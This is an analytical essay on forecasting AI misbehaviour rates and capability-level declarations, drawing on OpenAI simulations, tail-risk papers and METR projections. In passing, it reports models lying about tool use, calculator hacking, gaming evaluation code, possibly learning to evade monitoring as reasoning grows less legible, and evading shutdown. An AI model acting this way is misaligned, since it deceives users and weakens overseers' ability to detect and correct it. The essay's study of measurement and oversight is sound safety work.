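OpenAI chose the categories, supplied the conversations, ran the simulation and graded the replies with GPT-5, one of its own models, with no outside check. Because the same grader labels replies before and after release, the study measures how well the simulation predicts the grader's labels. If the grader misses half of all dangerous advice, the predicted and observed rates will both be half what they should be, and the forecast will still look accurate.

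A grader's false alarms distort the measured rate more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 5 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches all of it but wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. The measured rate is about 15 per 100,000, above the developer's threshold of 10, and two-thirds of the flagged replies are harmless. OpenAI validated its graders for earlier system cards, but it acknowledges that the one for fabricated facts has lower precision and that labels for any rare behaviour may be imprecise.

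Graders that rely on a model's reasoning also work less well if the reasoning becomes harder to read. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI simulated Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many serious misalignment flags as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also reports that Astra's monitorability, meaning how well an observer can infer what a model is doing from its reasoning, is lower than Sol's. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to missed misbehaviour. METR had written in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that far fewer signs of misbehaviour in future models could make it more worried, because the models might have learned to evade monitoring. METR considers it impossible to check whether they have without deep access to a developer's internal systems.

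### Failures too rare to sample

OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Even a million simulated replies have only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million. If they contain none, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in a million, which allows up to about 3,000 failures in a billion replies.

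The limit is higher for misbehaviour that nobody has thought to track. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. In the roughly 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies they audited, a behaviour with a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found no new behaviour, but the only evidence that it would detect one is that it would have caught calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1.

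*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) looks for signs of future misbehavior in harmless replies. A model that refuses a dangerous request may comply if someone repeats it a thousand times, so each request has an elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply to it will be harmful. These probabilities differ between requests even when a test produces no harmful replies, and the highest ones indicate what to expect when millions of people use the model.

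If p is the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds, Jones and colleagues expect it to follow

−ln p = C × n^(−k)

when n is large. They estimate C and k from the ten worst requests in the test. Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. The value of −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, one request in 10,000 will have a probability above 0.6%, and one in 100,000 above 2%. A test of 1,000 requests has then produced a forecast for 100,000.

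Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested this by asking Claude models for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to extrapolate to as many as 500,000. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to the transformed probabilities of all the requests instead of only the worst ones.

| What they forecast | Typical error, worst requests | Typical error, bell curve |
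|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst request | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of requests above a set probability | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |

An error of 50 is less serious than it sounds because most of these probabilities are tiny. To save time, Jones and colleagues measured the chance of one exact sentence or keyword, which is much rarer than a harmful reply in general. In a smaller experiment, they had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer each request at least 100 times and counted how many replies contained useful instructions. The typical error for the worst request was then a factor of 1.5. The forecasts were also right 75% of the time about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time, which is the closest the paper comes to testing a threshold.

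In the main experiment, the forecasts for the worst request were too low only 34% of the time, so they usually erred on the side of caution. But the paper's largest extrapolations cover a factor of about 1,000, while a popular model answers billions of requests. The method also assumes that people will make the same kinds of requests after release as in the test, but someone seeking dangerous instructions will change tactics after each refusal.

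Asking a model the same question thousands of times takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of samples needed by altering the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered one does so half the time. In 500 tries, the original will probably give none and the altered model about 250. Each harmful answer is then weighted by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the altered model's, which averages 1/5,000 here. Adding up the 250 weights and dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of one in 10,000. On five small open models, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for the same accuracy.

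Angell and colleagues also found that trying each request once reveals little about how a model will behave over many tries. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, and to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. Small changes in wording also affected the risk. Phi-4 had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia, and a 19% chance when the question was reworded. A forecast based on one wording of each request could therefore be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

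To forecast the worst case, the study used the rule that if a share F of requests is below some level of risk, the chance that at least one of n requests is above it is 1 − Fⁿ. If 99.9% of requests are below the level, 1,000 requests have a 63% chance of including at least one above it. Estimates from 30% of the study's requests matched the other 70% well, but the study split 25 rewordings of each question at random between the two groups, so nearly every request in the 70% was a rewording of one already tested. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most leading models.

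In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's replies. They keep the prompts that produce the worst replies, for example the worst tenth, generate similar prompts, and repeat. After four rounds, this reaches behaviour with a probability of about 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. With as few as 200 replies, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4, write far too much. However, their prompts are strings of words generated from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

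When a threshold is defined by how often a model fails in real use, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. If a failure occurs once in ten million replies, always in the riskiest 1% of conversations, a million replies sampled evenly would contain 0.1 cases on average, while 500,000 sampled from that 1% would contain five. The developer would have to know in advance which conversations are risky, and the method would still miss failures that a new feature causes in kinds of conversations nobody has had before.

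## How the misbehaviour forecasts did when rates barely changed

The developer's promise to delay any model that gives dangerous advice in more than 10 of every 100,000 replies sets a fixed threshold. For a forecast of whether the rate will rise or fall, the threshold is instead the old model's rate. If that rate was 8 per 100,000 and the forecast for the new model is 9, the forecast margin is a factor of 1.13. This is well within the median error of a factor of 1.5 that OpenAI reports for its deployment simulations, so the forecast is near-threshold.

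Williams and colleagues tested 27 forecasts of whether the rate of a kind of harmful content would rise or fall, covering nine kinds at each of three model releases. They made each forecast by comparing a simulation of the new model with one of the old model, then checked it against the change in real use. They also forecast the same 27 changes using OpenAI's difficult prompts.

| Observed change in the rate | Simulation right | Difficult prompts right |
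|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

When rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation got 8 of 14 forecasts right (57%). Coin tosses would do at least as well about 40% of the time.

OpenAI concentrates on the larger changes because it considers them the most important to estimate correctly before a release. That is reasonable, but later accounts of the 92% success rate (12 of 13) leave out its conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation predicted 92% of error trends correctly, without mentioning the 1.5 cut-off. In their forum post, Williams and colleagues attribute the figure to their GPT-5.4 study, although only 4 of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4.

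### Sorting by the forecast instead of the result

Nobody knows before a release how much a rate will change, so a developer can't tell whether its forecast belongs to the group that got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases or the one that did so in 8 of 14. Sorting forecasts by their outcomes also makes them look more accurate than they are, as in the forecaster's dilemma. If a rate triples, a simulation that is off by a factor of 1.5 will still get the direction right.

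A developer does know how large a change the simulation predicts. Sorting the same 27 forecasts by predicted change gives a smaller contrast. The simulation was right in 10 of 12 cases (83%) where it predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 10 of 15 (67%) where it predicted a smaller change. These counts use rounded rates, and a few cases are close to the cut-off. In one, the simulation predicted that sexual content would fall by a factor of 1.49, but it rose.

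A large predicted change can be wrong. For GPT-5.2, the simulated rate of help with violent wrongdoing fell from 14.8 to 6.2 per 100,000, the second-largest predicted change of the 27. The real rate rose from 19.7 to 24.9.

Separating predicted rises from predicted falls shows which mistakes the simulation made.

| Predicted change | Rate rose | Rate fell |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of at least 1.5 times | 6 | 0 |
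| Smaller rise | 3 | 2 |
| Smaller fall | 3 | 7 |
| Fall of at least 1.5 times | 2 | 4 |

In five of the seven mistakes, the simulation predicted a fall and the rate rose. It predicted a fall in 16 cases, so it was wrong in 31% of them, and large predicted falls were no more reliable than small ones. If an extra safety review costs the developer a tenth as much as an unnoticed increase would, the developer should run the review whenever the chance of an increase is above 10%. The chance is higher than that even after a predicted fall, so the developer should run the review whatever the simulation predicts.

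The size of the predicted change matters more if the response is expensive. If delaying the model costs 70% of the expected loss from an increase, the developer might delay after a large predicted rise (6 of 6 came true) but not after a small one (3 of 5), though these rates come from only 11 cases.

### How little 27 forecasts can prove

Even if the 27 forecasts were independent, a gap at least as large as the one between 10 of 12 and 10 of 15 would arise by chance about 30% of the time. The 95% interval for the simulation's success rate is 52% to 98% for large predicted changes and 38% to 88% for small ones. The data are therefore compatible with no difference between the two groups.

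The forecasts are also related. For GPT-5.2, the simulation predicted that rates would fall in all nine categories, and they fell in six. A single fault that lowered every simulated rate could have produced all nine predictions, so they are closer to one forecast than to nine independent ones.

Each middle model's real rate is also used in two comparisons, one with the model before it and one with the model after. If the measured rate for GPT-5.1 was too high by chance, the data would show a rise at its release and a fall at the next. A forecaster could exploit this without running any test, by predicting that each rate will move in the opposite direction from last time. For the second and third releases, that rule gets 11 of 18 right, compared with 13 for the simulation and 12 for the difficult prompts. The rule has the benefit of hindsight, but its score shows that the simulation had only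 a small advantage.

Some of the correct forecasts depended on very few replies. The simulation was right about extremism at all three releases, but the simulated rates were between 0.7 and 1.9 per 100,000. If each simulation covered about 200,000 replies, as these rates suggest, the rates correspond to one, two or three cases, and each of the three forecasts depended on a difference of a single reply.

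GPT-5.4 is the only release for which the researchers made their forecasts before seeing the results. Forecasts from the simulation and from the difficult prompts were each right in 7 of 9 categories. The simulation forecasts were right for all four large changes and three of the five small ones, while the difficult-prompt forecasts were right for two of the large changes and all five small ones.

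### The comparison with no change

A forecast of the new rate should at least be more accurate than assuming the old rate will continue. Williams and colleagues registered as their main hypothesis for GPT-5.4 that their simulation would beat this no-change baseline, but the results did not support it. Although the simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

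The simulation did much better where rates moved, winning in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and in 3 of the 9 where it changed less. The paper suggests two reasons: many of GPT-5.4's rates were similar to GPT-5.2's, and the simulation has a fixed bias that matters most when a rate hardly changes.

Much of this contrast follows from how the categories are sorted. The no-change baseline's multiplicative error is the size of the observed change. If evaluators select categories that changed by less than 1.5 times, they select the ones where the baseline's error is below 1.5. The published rates give these median errors:

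| Observed change | Simulation's median error | No-change baseline's median error |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The simulation was about equally accurate in both groups. The baseline's error inevitably doubled in the group that contained only large changes.

Here too, the contrast disappears when the categories are sorted by how much change the simulation forecast. The simulation beat the baseline in 4 of the 8 categories where its forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 7 of the other 12. A developer that saw such a large difference would therefore have had no better than an even chance of improving its estimate by switching from the old rate to the simulation's forecast.

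Some of those disagreements came from the simulated environment, which made several rates too low for both models. Comparing two simulations removes such a bias only if it affects both models equally. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) acknowledges "sometimes significant biases" in its estimates and reports that GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations had caused false positives, and that these might have affected the two models differently.

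### Three versions of one result

How the simulation compared with the no-change baseline differed at each stage of the analysis. For each version, Williams and colleagues report the simulation's average log-likelihood penalty relative to the baseline's. The table gives this figure per 100,000 replies.

| Version | Categories won | Simulation's average penalty | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 4.8 higher | 0.64 |
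| Forecasts from 20 April, before anyone saw the results | 12 of 20 | 7.8 lower | 0.20 |
| Corrected after the results were known | 11 of 20 | 3.2 higher | 0.66 |

The April version put the simulation ahead of the no-change forecast, but not by enough to rule out luck. The researchers then found that someone had copied one of the no-change forecast's rates incorrectly. GPT-5.2 had fabricated facts in 267.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the registered figure was 74. Because GPT-5.4's rate was 322.3, the error made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was. Recalculating the penalty with both figures shows that this correction accounts for the whole shift between the second and third versions.

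A single number could change the result because the average gives frequent behaviours far more weight than rare ones. Three categories make up about four-fifths of the total difference in penalties, counting wins and losses alike:

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4's real rate | Simulation's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 100 higher |
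| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 97 lower |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 57 higher |

Leaving fabricated facts out of the average would put the simulation 1.8 points ahead of the baseline, while leaving out lying about tools instead would put it 8.5 points behind. The eleven categories of harmful content together make up only 7% of the total difference, so the average is almost no evidence of whether the simulation forecasts dangerous advice better than the baseline. A developer that cares about rare behaviour would need to weight the categories equally or according to their harm.

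The p-value of 0.66 doesn't show that the two methods are equally accurate either. Three categories dominated the average, so the test had little chance of detecting a modest advantage for the simulation.

### Whether the real rates had changed

The observed direction of a small change is uncertain too. The rate of violent content was 11.4 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 13.7 for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted a rise, and Williams and colleagues count that as correct. But these rates come from samples, and the standard error of the difference is

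√(r₁ / N₁ + r₂ / N₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rates and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of replies. The samples contained about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. With one reply per conversation, the standard error would be 2.8 per 100,000, larger than the difference of 2.3. Small differences between the paper's raw and adjusted rates imply that the GPT-5.2 sample contained more than 500,000 replies, which would bring the standard error down to about 2. In either case, the rise is only about one standard error, so the true rate may not have risen at all.

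In the *GPT-5.6 System Card*, OpenAI gives a formula for the noise in a ratio of two rates, which also shows how many cases it takes to detect a change. If each sample contains k cases and the true rates are equal, the ratio will fall within a factor of

e^(1.645 × √(2/k))

of 1 about 90% of the time. A change has to be larger than this to stand out from the noise.

| Smallest change that stands out | Cases needed in each sample | Replies needed at 10 cases per 100,000 |
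|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 33 | 330,000 |
| 1.2 times | 160 | 1.6 million |
| 1.1 times | 600 | 6 million |

Even with these samples, a true change of exactly the listed size would be detected only about half the time. The developer whose forecast rises from 8 to 9 per 100,000 would need several million replies from each model to confirm the increase after release.

Sampling noise can't explain all of the simulation's errors on small changes. If each real rate came from 700,000 independent replies, a forecaster who knew every true rate would expect to get about 12 of the 14 small changes right, because chance would reverse the observed direction of the rest. The simulation got 8 right. It was wrong about sexual content at all three releases, even though those rates were among the least noisy, because sexual content was the most common of the nine kinds of harmful content for three of the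 four models and the second most common for GPT-5.1.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted about as much harmful content overall as for GPT-5.5. The only predicted changes that passed its test for noise were the 40% rise in sexual content and a fall of roughly 40% in harmful replies about mental health. OpenAI had changed its simulation considerably by then, so its three earlier mistakes on sexual content may be a poor guide to the accuracy of this forecast.

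A test of this kind would have helped only modestly with the earlier forecasts. If each simulation covered 200,000 replies, about 10 of the 27 predicted changes would have passed, and 8 of those were right. Of the 17 that would have failed, 12 were right. The test can identify changes too small to distinguish from sampling noise, but it can't detect an unrealistic simulation or a shift in what users ask.

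### Variation during one model's time in service

Rates also change while the model stays the same, often by more from week to week than from one model to the next. But in the quarter of categories that varied most, Williams and colleagues found larger changes between models than between weeks, so the largest changes tended to come with new models. Their comparison excludes GPT-5.4 because its data cover too short a period.

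The standard error of 2 for violent content therefore understates the uncertainty, because it accounts for chance in which replies the researchers sampled but not in which weeks they measured. GPT-5.2's rate comes from 11 December to 31 January, which includes the Christmas holidays, and GPT-5.4's comes from two weeks in March. If people asked for more violent stories in March, the rate could have risen even if GPT-5.4 handled every request as GPT-5.2 would have.

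A developer can separate the two effects by running both models on the same conversations. This comparison, which the developer can make before release, shows whether the new model behaves worse when users ask the same things. The change in the real rate shows whether users encounter more misbehaviour, whatever the cause. A developer that promises a new model will be "no worse" than the last has to specify which measure it means and, if it means the real rate, how many weeks it will average over.

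## Forecasting which capability level a developer will declare

A capability level such as "High" in cybersecurity depends on the judgement of OpenAI's leaders, whereas graders can count misbehaviour, even if the count is noisy. Anyone forecasting the declared level has to predict both what the model will be able to do and what the company will conclude from the evidence.

Suppose the developer of the earlier example replaces its 50% trigger with a named level, and uses a score of 50% on the hacking test only as a sign that a model may have reached it. Its forecast of 52% still implies a 58% chance of scoring at least 50%. An outside forecaster thinks the developer will declare the level 95% of the time if the score reaches 50%, and 40% of the time if it doesn't, because other evidence may worry its experts. The chance of a declaration is then

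0.58 × 0.95 + 0.42 × 0.40 = 72%

If there is also a 10% chance that the developer will rewrite its levels first, the figure falls to 65%. All three added numbers describe the company rather than the model, and forecasters cannot get them by backtesting benchmark scores.

### Four questions about OpenAI's levels

In its survey for 2025, AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating in four areas by the end of the year. Epoch AI lists the median probabilities and the outcomes, so readers can calculate the Brier scores.

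| Rating | Median probability of a rise | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | void | none |

The average of the three scores is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, but this is very little evidence of poor forecasting. If all three probabilities had been exactly right and the events independent, all three ratings would have risen 12% of the time, and the expected average score would have been 0.23. The events weren't independent, because one company made all the decisions about a closely related series of models. We also can't tell from these data whether respondents could distinguish likely rises from unlikely ones, because every rating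 rose and someone who gave every rise a 100% chance would have a perfect score.

The average also depends on how the survey's organisers resolved one question. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to resolve the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as "ambiguous", because OpenAI had just replaced that category with a narrower one for biological and chemical capability. Epoch AI later reported it as a yes. Without that question, the average Brier score is 0.14, much better than a coin toss.

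Forecasters on Metaculus faced the same problem. In July 2025, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) stood at 40%, with nine forecasters. That month OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which the company rated "high" for biological risk, according to Axios. In November the question was still open at 40%. With so few forecasters, the forecast may have been neglected, but by then the only real doubt was whether a rating under OpenAI's new framework counted under the question's old wording.

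OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework also removed the persuasion category, which voided the question about it. The cybersecurity and autonomy questions could still be resolved because two models, Deep Research and o3-mini, had already reached "medium" in those areas. The new framework has only High and Critical levels, so if those models had come out a few months later, OpenAI might not have had a "medium" level to report.

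A model could reach "high" on biological and related risks by helping an expert develop a novel threat, or by helping someone with basic training create a known kind of threat. Epoch AI found that many respondents argued against the novel threat and underestimated how much models could help non-experts, which is probably another reason the forecast for this question was low. A level is easier to reach when a model can meet either of two conditions than when only one would count. If a model has a 20% chance of meeting each condition, and the two are independent, it has a 36% chance of meeting at least one.

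Some respondents also thought OpenAI would avoid reporting a higher risk. Epoch AI doubts that this explains much, since the same suspicion applied to the ratings that respondents expected to rise. OpenAI's later declarations suggest that it is willing to report high levels, but they can't rule out underreporting, because outsiders may never find out if a company decides not to declare a level its model has reached.

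### Treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time applied its safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached High, but could not rule it out.

OpenAI had set what it calls a canary threshold on each of three tests. One test uses professional hacking competitions, in which the model has to break into a system and recover hidden text. CVE-Bench measures how consistently the model can exploit known kinds of flaws in web applications without being told what they are. Cyber Range requires a complete attack on a simulated network. OpenAI considers strong results on all three necessary for the High level but not sufficient, because the tests lack the active defences and clutter of real networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the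 first model to pass all three. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short because it was not consistent enough.

The published scores would have given a forecaster little warning that GPT-5.3-Codex would be placed at a different capability level from GPT-5.2-Codex. The two models did equally well on the hacking competitions. The large gain on such tests had come earlier, when OpenAI's models rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Axios. On CVE-Bench, the score rose from 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex to 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges three times each, so the rise amounts to about three more successes in 102 attempts. The standard error of each score is about 5 percentage points if the challenges are independent. OpenAI also considered a third test, Cyber Range, so the small gain on CVE-Bench may not have determined the level.

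Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, saw a similar gap between the label and the results. In its *Model Evaluation*, GPT-5.3-Codex did well on bounded tasks but completed none of the CyScenarioBench scenarios, which require longer planning. Irregular describes "High" as a "conservative deployment posture" that canary thresholds may trigger. A forecast of the level based only on those scenarios would probably have been wrong.

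### How "cannot rule out" moves the line

OpenAI's rule for GPT-5.3-Codex is to assume that the model has reached a capability level unless the evidence shows otherwise, rather than to wait for strong evidence before declaring it. Statisticians would call this a one-sided test, in which only a result far enough below the threshold can reject the starting assumption.

On the hacking test with 400 tasks, the standard error at 50% is 2.5 points. If the developer must be 95% confident that a model is below 50%, the model has to score about 46% or lower, which is 1.645 standard errors below 50%. If the developer must instead be 95% confident that the model is above 50%, the score has to reach about 54%. The choice of rule therefore puts the effective line, the score at which the developer acts, about 4 points below or above the written line of 50%.

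| Number of tasks | Effective line if the developer must rule the level out | Effective line if it must prove the level |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 46% | 54% |
| 40 | 37% | 63% |

The forecast of a declaration depends heavily on the choice of rule. With a forecast score of 52% and a typical error of 9.5 points, the chance of a declaration is 74% if the effective line is 46%, and 41% if it is 54%. A forecaster who used the written line would say 58%, which is 16 points too low in the first case and 17 points too high in the second.

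Nobody knows which score corresponds to a named level such as "High", and this is usually a bigger problem than sampling noise. Suppose the developer's experts think a model reaches High at a score of around 65% on the hacking test, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A developer that wants to rule out High with 95% confidence has to act at about 49%, 16 points below its best estimate of where the level begins. As with the safety buffers discussed earlier, the size of this gap depends on how cautious the developer is, but here the threshold is uncertain as well as the score.

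As a further precaution, OpenAI counts refusals in its biology tests as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a model that refuses a dangerous question may still know the answer. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.2-Thinking refused 30% of the questions or gave only a safe, limited answer. The score OpenAI uses for the threshold decision could therefore be up to 30 points higher than the one in its chart, and a forecaster who extrapolates from the chart could underestimate it.

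Requiring a model to pass all three cybersecurity tests, by contrast, makes a High declaration less likely. If a model has High capability and each test independently has a 10% chance of missing it, the model will fail at least one test about 27% of the time. OpenAI also reviews other evidence, which may catch some of these cases. But if the company treats a single failed test as enough to rule out High, its rule is less cautious than a literal "cannot rule out" standard.

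### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI used the same phrase about Astra on 7 August 2026, this time for the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It tightened its security controls, began monitoring Astra for risky actions wherever the model worked as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new requirements. It did not give a probability that Astra had reached Critical.

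OpenAI declared the level 25 days later. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI could not determine Astra's capability level from benchmarks alone. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into its training data. So it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, then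 gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

These results are much stronger than the evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex, and they show the kind of ability that the definition describes. But the definition requires "many" critical systems, and the published examples cover one browser and one operating system. A forecaster who knew all of Astra's test results in advance would still have had to guess whether OpenAI would consider them enough.

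The wording of a question could have mattered as much as the model's ability. "Will OpenAI declare a model Critical by 31 August?" would have settled as no because the declaration came one day too late, even though OpenAI had been applying stricter controls for more than three weeks. "Will OpenAI treat a model as possibly Critical by 31 August?" would have settled as yes. *Safety overview* (2026), which OpenAI published when it released Astra on 3 September, repeated that the model met the threshold, so the ambiguity was gone by then.

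Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 puts the model above the company's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons and below the second, so Anthropic could have misjudged the level in either direction. The card also finds no sustained doubling in the speed of AI development. Because a doubling must be sustained to count, Anthropic could confirm one only some time after it began. If the required period were six months, for instance, a forecast of the declaration date would have to be six months later than a forecast of when the doubling begins.

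### Whether precaution makes a level less useful

The argument for acting on "cannot rule out" is that a missed crossing can do far more harm than an unnecessary safeguard, which corresponds to a low ratio in the cost-loss model. Poor elicitation can also make a model look less capable than it is. The rule also gives a developer a reason to improve its tests, because it has to test well enough to show that it doesn't need safeguards. A vague test would help it avoid them under a rule that required proof of a crossing.

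An early declaration also gives a company time to practise running safeguards. By September, OpenAI had been running safeguards for High cyber capability for almost seven months and had strengthened them with each release. If it had waited for definitive evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex, it might have had much less experience with them when Astra arrived.

This approach produces many false alarms. When the developer's experts place High at around 65% on the hacking test, a model that scores 55% has only a 16% chance of having reached High, but the developer would still declare the level. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks on Astra can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to hacking. At launch, it planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model for advanced security work. If that keeps defenders from fixing flaws that attackers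 can find by other means, a false alarm reduces safety as well as convenience.

A level declared as a precaution also isn't a measurement of the model's capability. In Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits" High in cybersecurity, while OpenAI says in its announcement that it lacks definitive evidence. Both statements led to the same safeguards. But a forecaster who predicted the model would lack High capability can't learn whether that was right, and someone counting models at each level can't tell confirmed cases from doubtful ones.

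Later declarations then become easy to predict and uninformative. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology, as it had the other GPT-5 models. All the models it compared scored below the median expert's 42% on one test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, but they beat the median expert on a virology test. A forecaster could have predicted the label from OpenAI's past practice without either result.

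A developer that treats a model as High as a precaution could also publish its estimate of the probability that the model has the capability, such as 30%. If it says only that it "cannot rule out" the capability, it could mean 5% or 50%. If outsiders later established what such models could do, they could score the published probabilities like any other forecasts.

### Warnings and projections months ahead

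OpenAI has also given warnings before declaring a level. In the system card for Deep Research, quoted by Binksmith and colleagues, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In its November 2025 card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI expected its models to reach High in cybersecurity "in the near future". By December, according to Axios, it was planning as though every new model might reach that level.

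| Level | Warning | Declaration | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, biology | by April 2025 | July 2025 | about 3 months or more |
| High, cybersecurity | November 2025 | 5 February 2026 | under 3 months |
| Critical, cybersecurity | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 25 days |

All three warnings came true quickly, so they are useful as a signal to prepare. They are hard to score as forecasts because none gave a date or a probability. They were also too vague to predict the level of a particular model. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex between the November warning and the February declaration, and judged it to be below High. Because OpenAI both issued the warnings and made the declarations, their success is partly evidence that the company acts consistently.

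METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 contains a more exact forecast from outside OpenAI. METR was concerned that a model could speed up AI research more than tenfold, or survive independently of people while evading attempts to shut it down. It measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and projected how long the time horizon of OpenAI's models might become over the next six months.

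METR repeatedly resampled its data to get a range of plausible growth rates and starting points, then projected each one forward. It also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI already had an equally capable model 60 days before the release. Its upper bound for each future date was the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon. METR believed that most other extrapolation methods would give less than 20 hours, still short of what it thought a model would need for either ability.

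This is also a one-sided test done in advance. METR only needed to show that a pessimistic forecast of the next model's horizon would remain below its level of concern, which didn't require an accurate prediction. A simple extrapolation gives a much lower figure. Over five months, the horizon would grow to about 4.4 hours if it doubled every seven months, and to about 6.4 hours if it doubled every four.

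The bound appears to have held for OpenAI's models. METR added GPT-5.4 to its list in April 2026, but the only figures for it come from a weak source, an article labelled as AI-generated. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives 5.7 hours under METR's standard rules and 13 hours with exploits counted as successes. If those figures are right, the standard result was close to the simple extrapolation, and the higher one was just inside the bound. The standard figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, two months after the date of the projection, was also below the bound, but the figure with cheating counted as success was far above it.

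The projection did not cover Anthropic's models, so 13 hours 25 minutes was not a limit for the whole industry. Within weeks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed that figure. The Decoder reports that the model, which METR added in May, was the first to exceed 16 hours.

A strict comparison is impossible because METR changed its tasks in January. If the 20-hour bound rose in the same proportion as GPT-5's horizon, it would be about 21 hours. METR cannot reliably measure horizons that long, so it could not have checked whether a model had passed either bound.

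METR most wanted to predict whether OpenAI's models would stay below its level of concern. In June, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. This agrees with the November forecast but isn't an independent check on it, because the June judgement relied partly on the same long-term trend that the forecast was based on.

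METR's bound applied only if the trend didn't break, for instance through an algorithmic breakthrough. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurances about its models, which it had not verified. Its earlier forecast for GPT-5 was even harder to prove wrong. It covered only further improvements no greater than the one from o3 to GPT-5, so a model that improved by more would have fallen outside the forecast rather than disproved it. METR recognised this circularity and tied the November projection to calendar time instead.

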